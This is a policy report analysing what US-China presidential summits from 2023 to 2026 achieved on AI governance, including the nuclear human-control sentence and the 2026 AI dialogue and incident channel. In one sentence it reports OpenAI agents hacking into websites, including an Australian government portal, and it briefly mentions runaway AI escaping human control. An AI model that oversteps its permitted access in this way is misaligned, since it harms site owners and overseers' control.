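# What US-China summits have achieved on artificial intelligence

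## What a summit can produce and how its results are reported

The presidents of the United States and China have repeatedly discussed artificial intelligence (AI) at their meetings since November 2023, first Joe Biden and Xi Jinping and later Donald Trump and Xi. After each meeting, one or both governments have claimed progress. The two countries have the world's strongest AI industries, so a rule that both accepted would cover most of the advanced systems now in use. It is unclear whether they have accepted any such rule, and they may only have agreed to keep talking. Judging which they have done requires some knowledge of how summits work and how governments report them.

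In this report, a summit is any meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, from a state visit to talks on the sidelines of a larger gathering.

### From preparation to publication

Presidents rarely negotiate text themselves. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on a Sunday at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. According to Anews' *US, China hold economic talks in New York* (2026), which drew on Fox Business, full delegations met first, and then the two ministers held private sessions. They wanted an outline that Trump could give a "thumbs up or thumbs down" before Xi arrived. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported that a working group would continue the talks the next day.

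Officials negotiate much of a summit's outcome before the presidents meet and are responsible for carrying it out afterwards. According to China's list of eight results from the visit, the two heads of state endorsed their negotiators' work on trade and instructed them to implement it. The list appeared in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement that presents Beijing's side and is not the newspaper's reporting. A finance minister can agree to another meeting, but committing the armed forces requires a president's authority.

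Each government then publishes its own account. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on the last night of the visit. CNA reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* that Beijing did not immediately comment. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed the AI results the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

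ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' AI passages, which match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Negotiators had evidently settled most of the wording, though the two governments issued it separately. The White House puts the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council, its cabinet, puts it "in November 2026". The White House also calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's new name for AI. It claimed that the two sides had agreed to use that term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese passage calls the subject AI.

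### What each kind of document commits a government to

Under international law, whether a document is binding depends on what the parties intended, not on its title. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". In 1994 the International Court of Justice found that the signed minutes of a meeting of Gulf foreign ministers were a binding agreement. That ruling has little practical effect on US-China summits, because neither country accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Under American law, a treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though presidents can make other binding agreements without it.

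A joint statement is a text that both governments agree on and publish, and it usually creates no legal duty. In 1982, the Reagan administration told the Senate that its communiqué with China on arms sales to Taiwan was a statement of policy, not an international agreement. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations observes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that Beijing still treats that communiqué and its two predecessors as the foundation of the whole relationship. Joint statements have practical force because a government that departs from one has to justify going against a text it accepted.

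A readout is one government's account of a meeting, which the other side has not agreed to and which binds nobody. It is good evidence of what the publishing government wants others to believe, but weaker evidence of what the other side accepted. *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, compares the accounts of the May 2026 summit. The Chinese readouts named Taiwan as the most important issue between the two countries, and the White House left it out. The Chinese readouts omitted commitments that the White House said China had made on rare earths, metals needed for much advanced manufacturing.

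The two governments can also use the same words and mean different things by them. Both reported in May that they wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu argues that in Washington the phrase often implies reducing risk between rivals, while Beijing also means by it that the United States should respect China's "core interests", above all Taiwan. In May the basis of this relationship was "fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). By September both governments had put "respect" ahead of these, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi promptly explained that respect covers core interests.

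A fact sheet is a readout that lists results. The White House favours fact sheets and writes them largely for an American audience. One government can use a fact sheet to announce the other's promises. In *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House listed a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed export controls on rare earths. China's commerce ministry had announced only a one-year suspension of its newest controls.

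The verbs in a fact sheet can help distinguish requests from commitments. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of the September text, in a sympathetic frame. According to that text, Trump "urged" Xi to increase production of refined petroleum products and "advocated for" arms control negotiations that would include Russia, without indicating how China responded. By contrast, the text states that China "will import at least 10 million metric tons" of coal in 2027 and again in 2028, which can be checked against customs figures.

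A memorandum of understanding is a document in which two sides, often ministries, set out what each will do. Whether it is legally binding depends on its wording. Lawyers who want to avoid a legal duty write "intend" or "should" instead of the "shall" used in treaties. Trump and his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, disagreed publicly about whether memoranda are binding in February 2019, while Chinese negotiators were in the Oval Office. Trump said memoranda meant nothing to him. Lighthizer replied that a memorandum is a contract, then promised to stop using the term. Since 2023, US law has required the State Department to send Congress the texts of binding agreements and the more significant non-binding ones, so a signed memorandum on AI would be harder to conceal than a spoken understanding.

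An official's remark to the press is normally the weakest form a summit result can take. It can bind a state in rare cases: in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by public statements, some made at press conferences, that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But in that case a president and his ministers were announcing what France itself would do, whereas Bessent's remark on military AI in November 2026 was one official's report of what two other people had agreed. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes" and then only of "major" military operations. In Xinhua's account of the same meeting, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets beside Bessent's, Xi proposed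 that the two countries ensure AI stays under human control, with no reference to military operations. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the principle would work.

### Six rungs

Titles and announcements are poor guides to what a summit achieved, so the scale below grades outcomes by what has demonstrably happened, with a test for each level.

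1. The subject came up. At least one government's account mentions it.
2. The sides agreed to talk. Both accounts announce a future exchange, or a channel that officials will set up.
3. A dialogue or channel exists and officials have used it. There is a meeting with a date and known participants, or a message that one side sent and the other received.
4. Both leaders endorse a shared principle. The same rule appears in both governments' accounts, in terms that plausibly mean the same thing.
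5. Written and specific commitments exist. A text sets out who must do what, by when, and how the other side will know.
6. The governments carry out the commitments, and each can check the other. The evidence comes from inspections, exchanged data or some other source that the party under scrutiny does not control.

The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles passed through all six. NATO raised the subject in December 1979, when it offered Moscow talks on the new Soviet SS-20 missile while preparing to station American missiles in Europe. Negotiations opened in Geneva in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, as the American missiles began to arrive, and talks resumed only in March 1985. That November, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in a joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and supported the idea of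 an interim agreement on these missiles. Their next summit, at Reykjavik in 1986, ended without a deal. They signed the treaty in Washington in December 1987, and the US Senate approved it 93 to 5.

The treaty required each side to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years of the treaty taking effect in June 1988. An attached memorandum of understanding, which was binding because it was part of the treaty, listed the numbers and locations of the missiles and their launchers. Inspectors checked those figures on site, watched the destruction, and for years afterwards could return at short notice to confirm that closed bases had stayed closed.

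They also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one plant in each country. The Americans chose Votkinsk, west of the Urals, because the factory there still built a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors at the gate could tell the two apart with imaging equipment, but satellite photographs were not a reliable way to do so. By the deadline the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

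A commitment on a higher rung is firmer but not always more useful. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Washington accused Moscow in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. The risk reduction centres, a communications link that the two governments had agreed to set up three months before signing the treaty, outlasted it. A firm commitment can also be trivial. The September 2026 fact sheet includes a commitment of two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, which is easy to verify. In an emergency, a telephone that somebody answers would be more useful than many verified promises on lesser matters. Governments also don't always climb the rungs in order, since two leaders can endorse a principle without any dialogue behind it.

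The most important distinction on the ladder is between a channel and a framework. A channel is a standing way for one government to reach the other, with no duty to use it or to be candid. A framework sets out in writing duties that a government could be caught failing to meet. A telephone line that officials may use to warn of a serious AI incident is a channel. It becomes part of a framework if each government must report defined kinds of incident within a fixed number of hours and the other can find out about a failure to report. When the two governments announced their incident channel in September, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give.

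Officials and journalists use "framework" more loosely, for almost any outline of a deal. Liu applies a stricter standard to the Board of Investment, one of two economic bodies that Trump and Xi launched in May 2026. She writes that a serious investment framework would have to settle which Chinese investments are welcome and what counts as control of a company or as access to sensitive data. The announcements settled none of these questions. She calls the boards "a management device" but still sees value in them, because regular contact lets both governments raise complaints before a dispute escalates.

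### Who negotiates, and what that leaves out

AI does not clearly belong to any one department in either government. Diplomats led the May 2024 talks in Geneva, where officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation headed by China's foreign ministry. By September 2026, economic negotiators had taken over the subject. Bessent led for the United States, joined by Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and He Lifeng led for China. China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as the state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The foreign ministers have a separate channel. Wang Yi and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke by telephone a few days before the New York talks, and Wang discussed the relationship as a whole, according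 to Global Times' *China, US hold economic and trade talks in New York*.

The advantage of this arrangement is that the economic teams meet often (New York was their eighth round) and report to leaders who want results. The arrangement also puts AI in the same talks as tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths, where either side could hold up progress on one subject to gain something on another.

US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, fall outside these officials' reach. The Commerce Department administers them, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has differed with Bessent over chip restrictions. Greer said the controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times. Bessent still described a broad purpose for the dialogue in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*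 (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Military AI is the subject least suited to the economic track. The Treasury has no authority over the Pentagon, and He Lifeng is a vice-premier in the State Council, while China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Neither negotiator can set military rules on what a weapon may do without a person's approval. After the September summit, Wang Yi listed regular dialogue between the two militaries separately from the work of the trade and finance departments. A promise about weapons made in the economic talks therefore has to go up to the two presidents and then back down through defence officials who did not lead the negotiation.

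## What the Biden-Xi meetings agreed, 2023 to 2024

Under Biden, diplomats and White House officials handled AI issues with China, and most of the work took place within a year. In November 2023, at Woodside in California, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met for those talks once, in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is the firmest result of the period, and it came from a negotiation separate from the Geneva talks.

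### Woodside: talks, but no pledge

The United States wanted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons before Woodside. In 2022 it had promised, with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of its own nuclear decisions. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed making this a global rule. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* describes the aim as an accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision.

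Four days before the presidents met, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post (*Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*) that two sources expected a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads.

There were good reasons to doubt the report. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) says that US official Matt Murray told reporters before the summit that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI. Washington had also just cut a sentence on nuclear weapons from its own declaration on military AI. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the sentence might have stopped other states from endorsing the declaration. China had not endorsed either version. The day before the summit, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks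 on AI* made a more modest forecast, which proved correct. It also quoted the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who thought Beijing would use a working group "to complain about tech controls".

Biden and Xi announced no pledge on AI in weapons at their 15 November 2023 meeting, and neither government's account of the meeting mentions the subject. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a New York Times report that the two sides set up no formal discussions on AI in nuclear command. Biden's aides said instead that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi.

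The presidents agreed to establish government talks on AI, which Xinhua announced first in a short dispatch, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The fuller US and Chinese accounts differ on what the talks were for. The White House, in its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), said they were to address "the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), listed the talks among areas of "dialogue and cooperation" and did not mention AI risk. In the same text, Xi called AI a field of common interest and protested against US export controls, investment screening and sanctions.

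The two governments had therefore agreed to talk about AI without settling what the talks would cover. Neither account gave a date, a level of seniority or a number of meetings. Both were more specific about the military contacts that the presidents restored that day, which they listed by name. On AI, the Woodside meeting reached the second rung of the scale set out earlier, because both accounts announced a future exchange.

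### Geneva: one meeting, two complaints

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation's leaders were Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC, the president's foreign policy staff), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Commerce Department also took part.

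Yang Tao, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs, led the Chinese delegation, according to a ministry social media post translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The American statement lists the Chinese bodies present but does not name him. His delegation included officials from the ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces, so the meeting was poorly placed to settle anything about weapons. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (Harjani, 2024) describes the participants as mid-level officials.

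American officials had played down the meeting in advance. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quoted one as saying that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables". *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) reported that officials expected no joint statement. They planned to discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety", what each was doing at home, and how the world should govern the technology.

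The Americans also limited the agenda. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported that an official ruled out joint research and said US policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation". BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024) reported that the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match the American promise on nuclear weapons, but that the official would not say whether the issue would have priority in Geneva.

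Each side then published its own account. Both described a discussion of AI risks and how each country manages them, and both used diplomatic words such as "constructive", but they had little else in common. The White House said the United States had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China). *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that its spokesperson did not explain what misuse she meant.

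The Chinese account called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. It also recorded a protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) translated this as a "solemn position", and Geopolitechs as a "stern stance". Each government published its own complaint but not the other's.

Two years later, four people who had attended gave a less guarded account to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI (systems that escape human control) as academic, and soon turned the discussion to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

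Sullivan (2026) gives a more favorable account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but maintains that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. He does not name the areas, and neither government listed any at the time. His claim may be true, but outsiders cannot check whether the two delegations had the same areas in mind.

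China-US Focus (2024) recorded no decisions, deliverables or joint statement from the meeting. The meeting still put AI on the third rung, because it had a date and known participants. The Americans had described this first meeting as an exchange of views, so the result was roughly what they had promised. The meeting would count for more if the officials had met again.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

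The two governments found it easier to support each other's resolutions at the United Nations, where neither had to concede anything directly to the other. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution drafted by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China joined more than 120 countries in sponsoring it, as Han reported. On 1 July the Assembly adopted, also without a vote, a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

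The resolutions reflect their sponsors' priorities. In the American text, the Assembly calls on countries not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. In the Chinese text, it asks for international help with skills and infrastructure, and for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Beijing can quote that phrase against American export controls, although the resolution does not mention them.

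By backing each General Assembly resolution, the two governments formally endorsed the same text on AI, which they did not do at their summits. Endorsing them required little of either government, however, because resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations and both texts leave out military uses. The resolutions also had well over a hundred other sponsors, so neither country was making a promise to the other in particular. The presidents still cited the resolutions in Lima as evidence of progress.

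### Lima: one sentence in several versions

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit in Peru, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI, maintain human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and develop military AI with care.

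The Chinese foreign ministry published two different texts the next day. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is the formal readout, timed at 08:28. The second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), is a longer account by the ministry's spokesperson, timed at 12:04.

| Subject | US readout (White House) | Chinese readout (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | Chinese overview (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) |
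|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same, with "stressed" for "affirmed" | The same as the US text |
| AI risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Military AI | "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

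The overview lists all three points among the meeting's "common understandings," which indicates that Beijing accepted more than the nuclear sentence. However, Beijing left the points on risk and military AI out of its formal readout, the more authoritative text, which suggests that it attached less weight to them. The overview also shows some movement in China's use of the word "responsible." A year earlier, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had told Breaking Defense that China often refused to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considered the word politically charged.

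The sentence about nuclear weapons does not mention AI in the American readout or in either ministry text. It is linked to AI only by appearing in a passage on the subject. Xinhua made the link explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), reporting that the presidents stressed human control "instead of AI". The two governments do not appear to disagree on this, since Sullivan also described the sentence to reporters as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. The texts do not specify what it would require of either country's forces.

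The two sides used different names for the result, and Sullivan used more than one. On the night of the meeting he said the readout would present it "as an agreement", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The wording in the readout is "affirmed the need", which expresses a shared belief rather than a commitment. In his later essay, Sullivan calls the sentence a "joint statement", although the governments issued it in separate documents. The result fits the fourth rung because both leaders endorsed the same rule in nearly identical words, without definitions, deadlines or checks.

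### How the sentence came about

The sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan. If so, the work began before the Woodside meeting and continued after that meeting failed to produce the hoped-for pledge. He says the delay arose because Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a bilateral text would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

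China's public conduct supports him. In September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries at a conference on military AI in Seoul backed a non-binding text on human control of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Xi accepted the Lima sentence only two months later. The sentence cannot have come from China's arms control talks with the United States, because China had suspended them in July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

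The Lima text covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul text, as quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), requires human control "for all actions" concerning their use. The narrower scope may have made the Lima text easier for Beijing to accept, as may the chance to announce it alongside an American president instead of joining a document that others had drafted. China has not confirmed either explanation. When a reporter asked how China's position had changed, Sullivan replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, and left the press "to fill in the gaps".

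Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is more sceptical about what the negotiators achieved. Neither country made its policy depend on the other's, so they exchanged no concessions about the weapons themselves. On this account, the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce a position that each could have taken alone. The United States had already taken that position in 2022.

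This is consistent with Sullivan's account of a long and difficult negotiation. A government can find a rule easy to follow and still dislike affirming it at a rival's request. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing would regard any limit on its AI capabilities as a form of arms control, which it deeply distrusts. On this view, Xi's concession was to endorse such a rule at all. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, and that "you need to start somewhere".

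Most of what is publicly known about the bargaining comes from Sullivan, who played a large part in it and has reason to stress its importance. But others broadly agree with his ranking of the results. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes of the official talks as modest and the Lima sentence as the most significant advance.

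### Why there was no second round

American officials had presented the Geneva talks as the first in a series, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). China's account of Sullivan's talks with Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024 mentioned holding a second round of AI talks at a suitable time, but there is no record of one. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review describes a "two-year halt" in official contacts on AI safety.

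The Lima documents already showed signs that the AI dialogue was lapsing. Both governments praised the dialogue they had held, but neither announced another session. The White House called for continued use of diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial and financial channels, and the Chinese foreign ministry singled out the dialogues on military, economic and financial matters, but neither listed AI separately.

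Neither government appears to have explained why the talks stopped. The change of administration accounts for the period after January 2025. When Sullivan was asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." But the election doesn't explain why Biden's officials held no second meeting in the eight months they had left after Geneva, a period in which they negotiated the Lima sentence.

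The way the talks began probably better explains why there was no second round. The two sides set no timetable at Woodside, so neither missed a deadline. The Americans came to discuss technical risks and had ruled out negotiating their technology restrictions, which the Chinese most wanted to discuss. Beijing therefore had little to gain from a second meeting on the same terms. Sullivan and Wang could pursue the sentence on nuclear weapons through their own contacts, without such a meeting.

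Official talks on AI resumed in New York in September 2026, but as a new process led by the economic negotiators rather than a second round of the Geneva talks.

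## What the Trump-Xi meetings agreed, 2025 to 2026

Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, in Busan, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. AI was a minor subject in Busan but had become a prominent one by the Washington meeting, when the two governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a more ambitious measure, a rule that humans must be involved in major military operations. No written statement contains that rule, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the incident channel was working.

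### Busan: trade first

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after weeks of escalation over tariffs and rare earths. According to the American account in Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, China agreed to buy soybeans, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and suspend new controls on rare earth exports. The United States agreed to lower some tariffs and to delay a rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until 10 November 2026. A few items affected the chip industry, including an end to Chinese investigations of American semiconductor companies, but none dealt with AI safety or the military use of AI.

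In the Chinese readout, Xi named several fields in which the two countries could cooperate, including AI, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. That puts AI at the lowest level of the scale. Neither government announced talks on AI, and officials held none for almost eleven months.

### Beijing: a protocol or a dialogue

Brookings traces the revival of the subject to an announcement by the American AI company Anthropic on 7 April 2026. The company said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic set up a programme to help selected organisations protect their systems against the kind of attacks Mythos made possible. None of these organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

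Trump travelled to Beijing five weeks later for a summit on 14 and 15 May. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The White House left this out of its fact sheet of 17 May. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* summarises the sheet's items on 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, and lists none on AI.

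China confirmed less than Bessent had announced. On 19 May the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leaders had agreed to conduct an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. A dialogue commits the two governments only to meeting. In diplomacy a protocol is usually a written text that commits the states that sign it, though Bessent may have meant only an agreed procedure.

Beijing also had a practical reason to prefer a dialogue, although it has not publicly explained its preference. Almost all of China's models are open source, according to Brookings, so anyone can download and change them without the developer's knowledge. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers. A commitment to keep powerful models away from criminals or terrorists would therefore restrict Chinese developers more than American ones.

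No text of a protocol has become public. The passages on AI that the two governments published in September mention neither a protocol nor non-state actors. In the meantime, the US government acted alone, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still reserved the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. These restrictions applied to foreign governments as well as to criminals, so they were no substitute for a protocol shared with China.

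The dialogue was also slow to start. In July Brookings reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. On 24 July, more than two months after the summit, the foreign ministry's Lin Jian was still saying that China was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

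### New York: the first session

The task went to He Lifeng, who met Bessent in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began. Xinhua's account of the session, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the trade talks in general terms and includes one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The subject was more important to Bessent, who, according to Berkowitz, concentrated on creating the incident channel.

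*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, gave a fuller account two months later. According to the report, the delegations had a frank exchange on the potential risks of AI and on the public interest, and agreed in New York to set up a dedicated channel for major AI incidents and to hold another round before the end of the year. The report names no official as its source for these details, but they fit the timing, since the presidents announced much the same things five days later.

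The New York session put the dialogue on the third rung, but it is harder to judge whether the meeting was suited to producing technical results. Brookings had argued in July that the Geneva talks of 2024 went wrong partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. It urged both governments to send senior officials and specialists together. The two sides were better matched in New York, where economic policymakers led both delegations. But the published accounts name only Bessent, Greer and He, none of whom is an AI specialist.

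### Washington: a dialogue, a channel and a new name

The White House fact sheet on Xi's visit covers the AI results in a few sentences, which the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The new Super Intelligence Dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI".

A commitment to exchange views does not require either government to hand over data, answer a particular question or change what its companies do. The text also leaves out how often the dialogue will meet and at what level.

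Even the November deadline was open to interpretation. The two governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted New York as the first. The more natural reading is that the next exchange would be separate from the meeting that Trump and Xi had planned for November, since it belongs to a dialogue that the same passage creates. The Korea Times, however, took the phrase to refer to the presidents' meeting itself. On that reading, the two presidents could keep the promise by discussing AI themselves, and their officials would not need to meet.

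The promise of an incident channel was just as brief, and its value depends on details that neither government has published. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asks whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. The second answer depends on the first. Treasury officials could deal with a market crash, but a stolen model would fall to police and intelligence services, and an intrusion to cyber defence agencies. By November, the American company OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks online, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

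The White House claimed an agreement to use the name "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", as worded in Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). Trump prefers the term because "artificial" suggests to him that the intelligence is fake. When a reporter asked about the change on 26 September, China's foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The reply, published in the Guangzhou news outlet 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout its comment on the name.

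Two days later Guo Jiakun returned to the phrase he had used in May. He said that China was willing to keep up exchanges with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language dispatch *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Beijing did not contradict Trump, but it did not adopt his term either. The difference in wording is mostly harmless, but it could matter if the two sides ever dispute what the dialogue covers. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, a definition that would exclude the AI in a present-day drone.

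China also announced that the two armed forces had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The announcement set no date and did not mention AI, but the memorandum still matters for AI because the economic negotiators cannot speak for the armed forces. The two sides had made a similar promise in October 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, and Dong Jun, the Chinese defence minister, agreed in Malaysia to establish military channels, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

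Trump set limits on the cooperation as soon as Xi left. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led China by a year or more, and said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up."

These remarks are compatible with the agreed text, because a warning line requires neither a slowdown nor a transfer of technology. But they rule out a larger bargain for now. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official cited by Brookings, wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. Trump had just rejected constraints on the American side. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve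 talks. A president who thought his country was losing might see any contact on AI as a concession.

### Seven weeks of preparation

Neither government seemed eager to explain the new dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the "competent department", which she did not name, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (*中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). Her answer is consistent with He Lifeng's leading role.

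Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reports that he mentioned the exchange of testing methods and an agreement to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The word "serious" was a small addition to the September text, which refers only to incidents.

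In May Bessent had spoken of keeping models away from non-state actors. His November agenda was broader but required less of either government. It closely resembles Brookings's July proposal that specialists from both countries compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on concessions from the other. Washington also had more to contribute than in the spring, because Trump had since signed an executive order creating a framework for AI companies to work with the government on the risks of their models.

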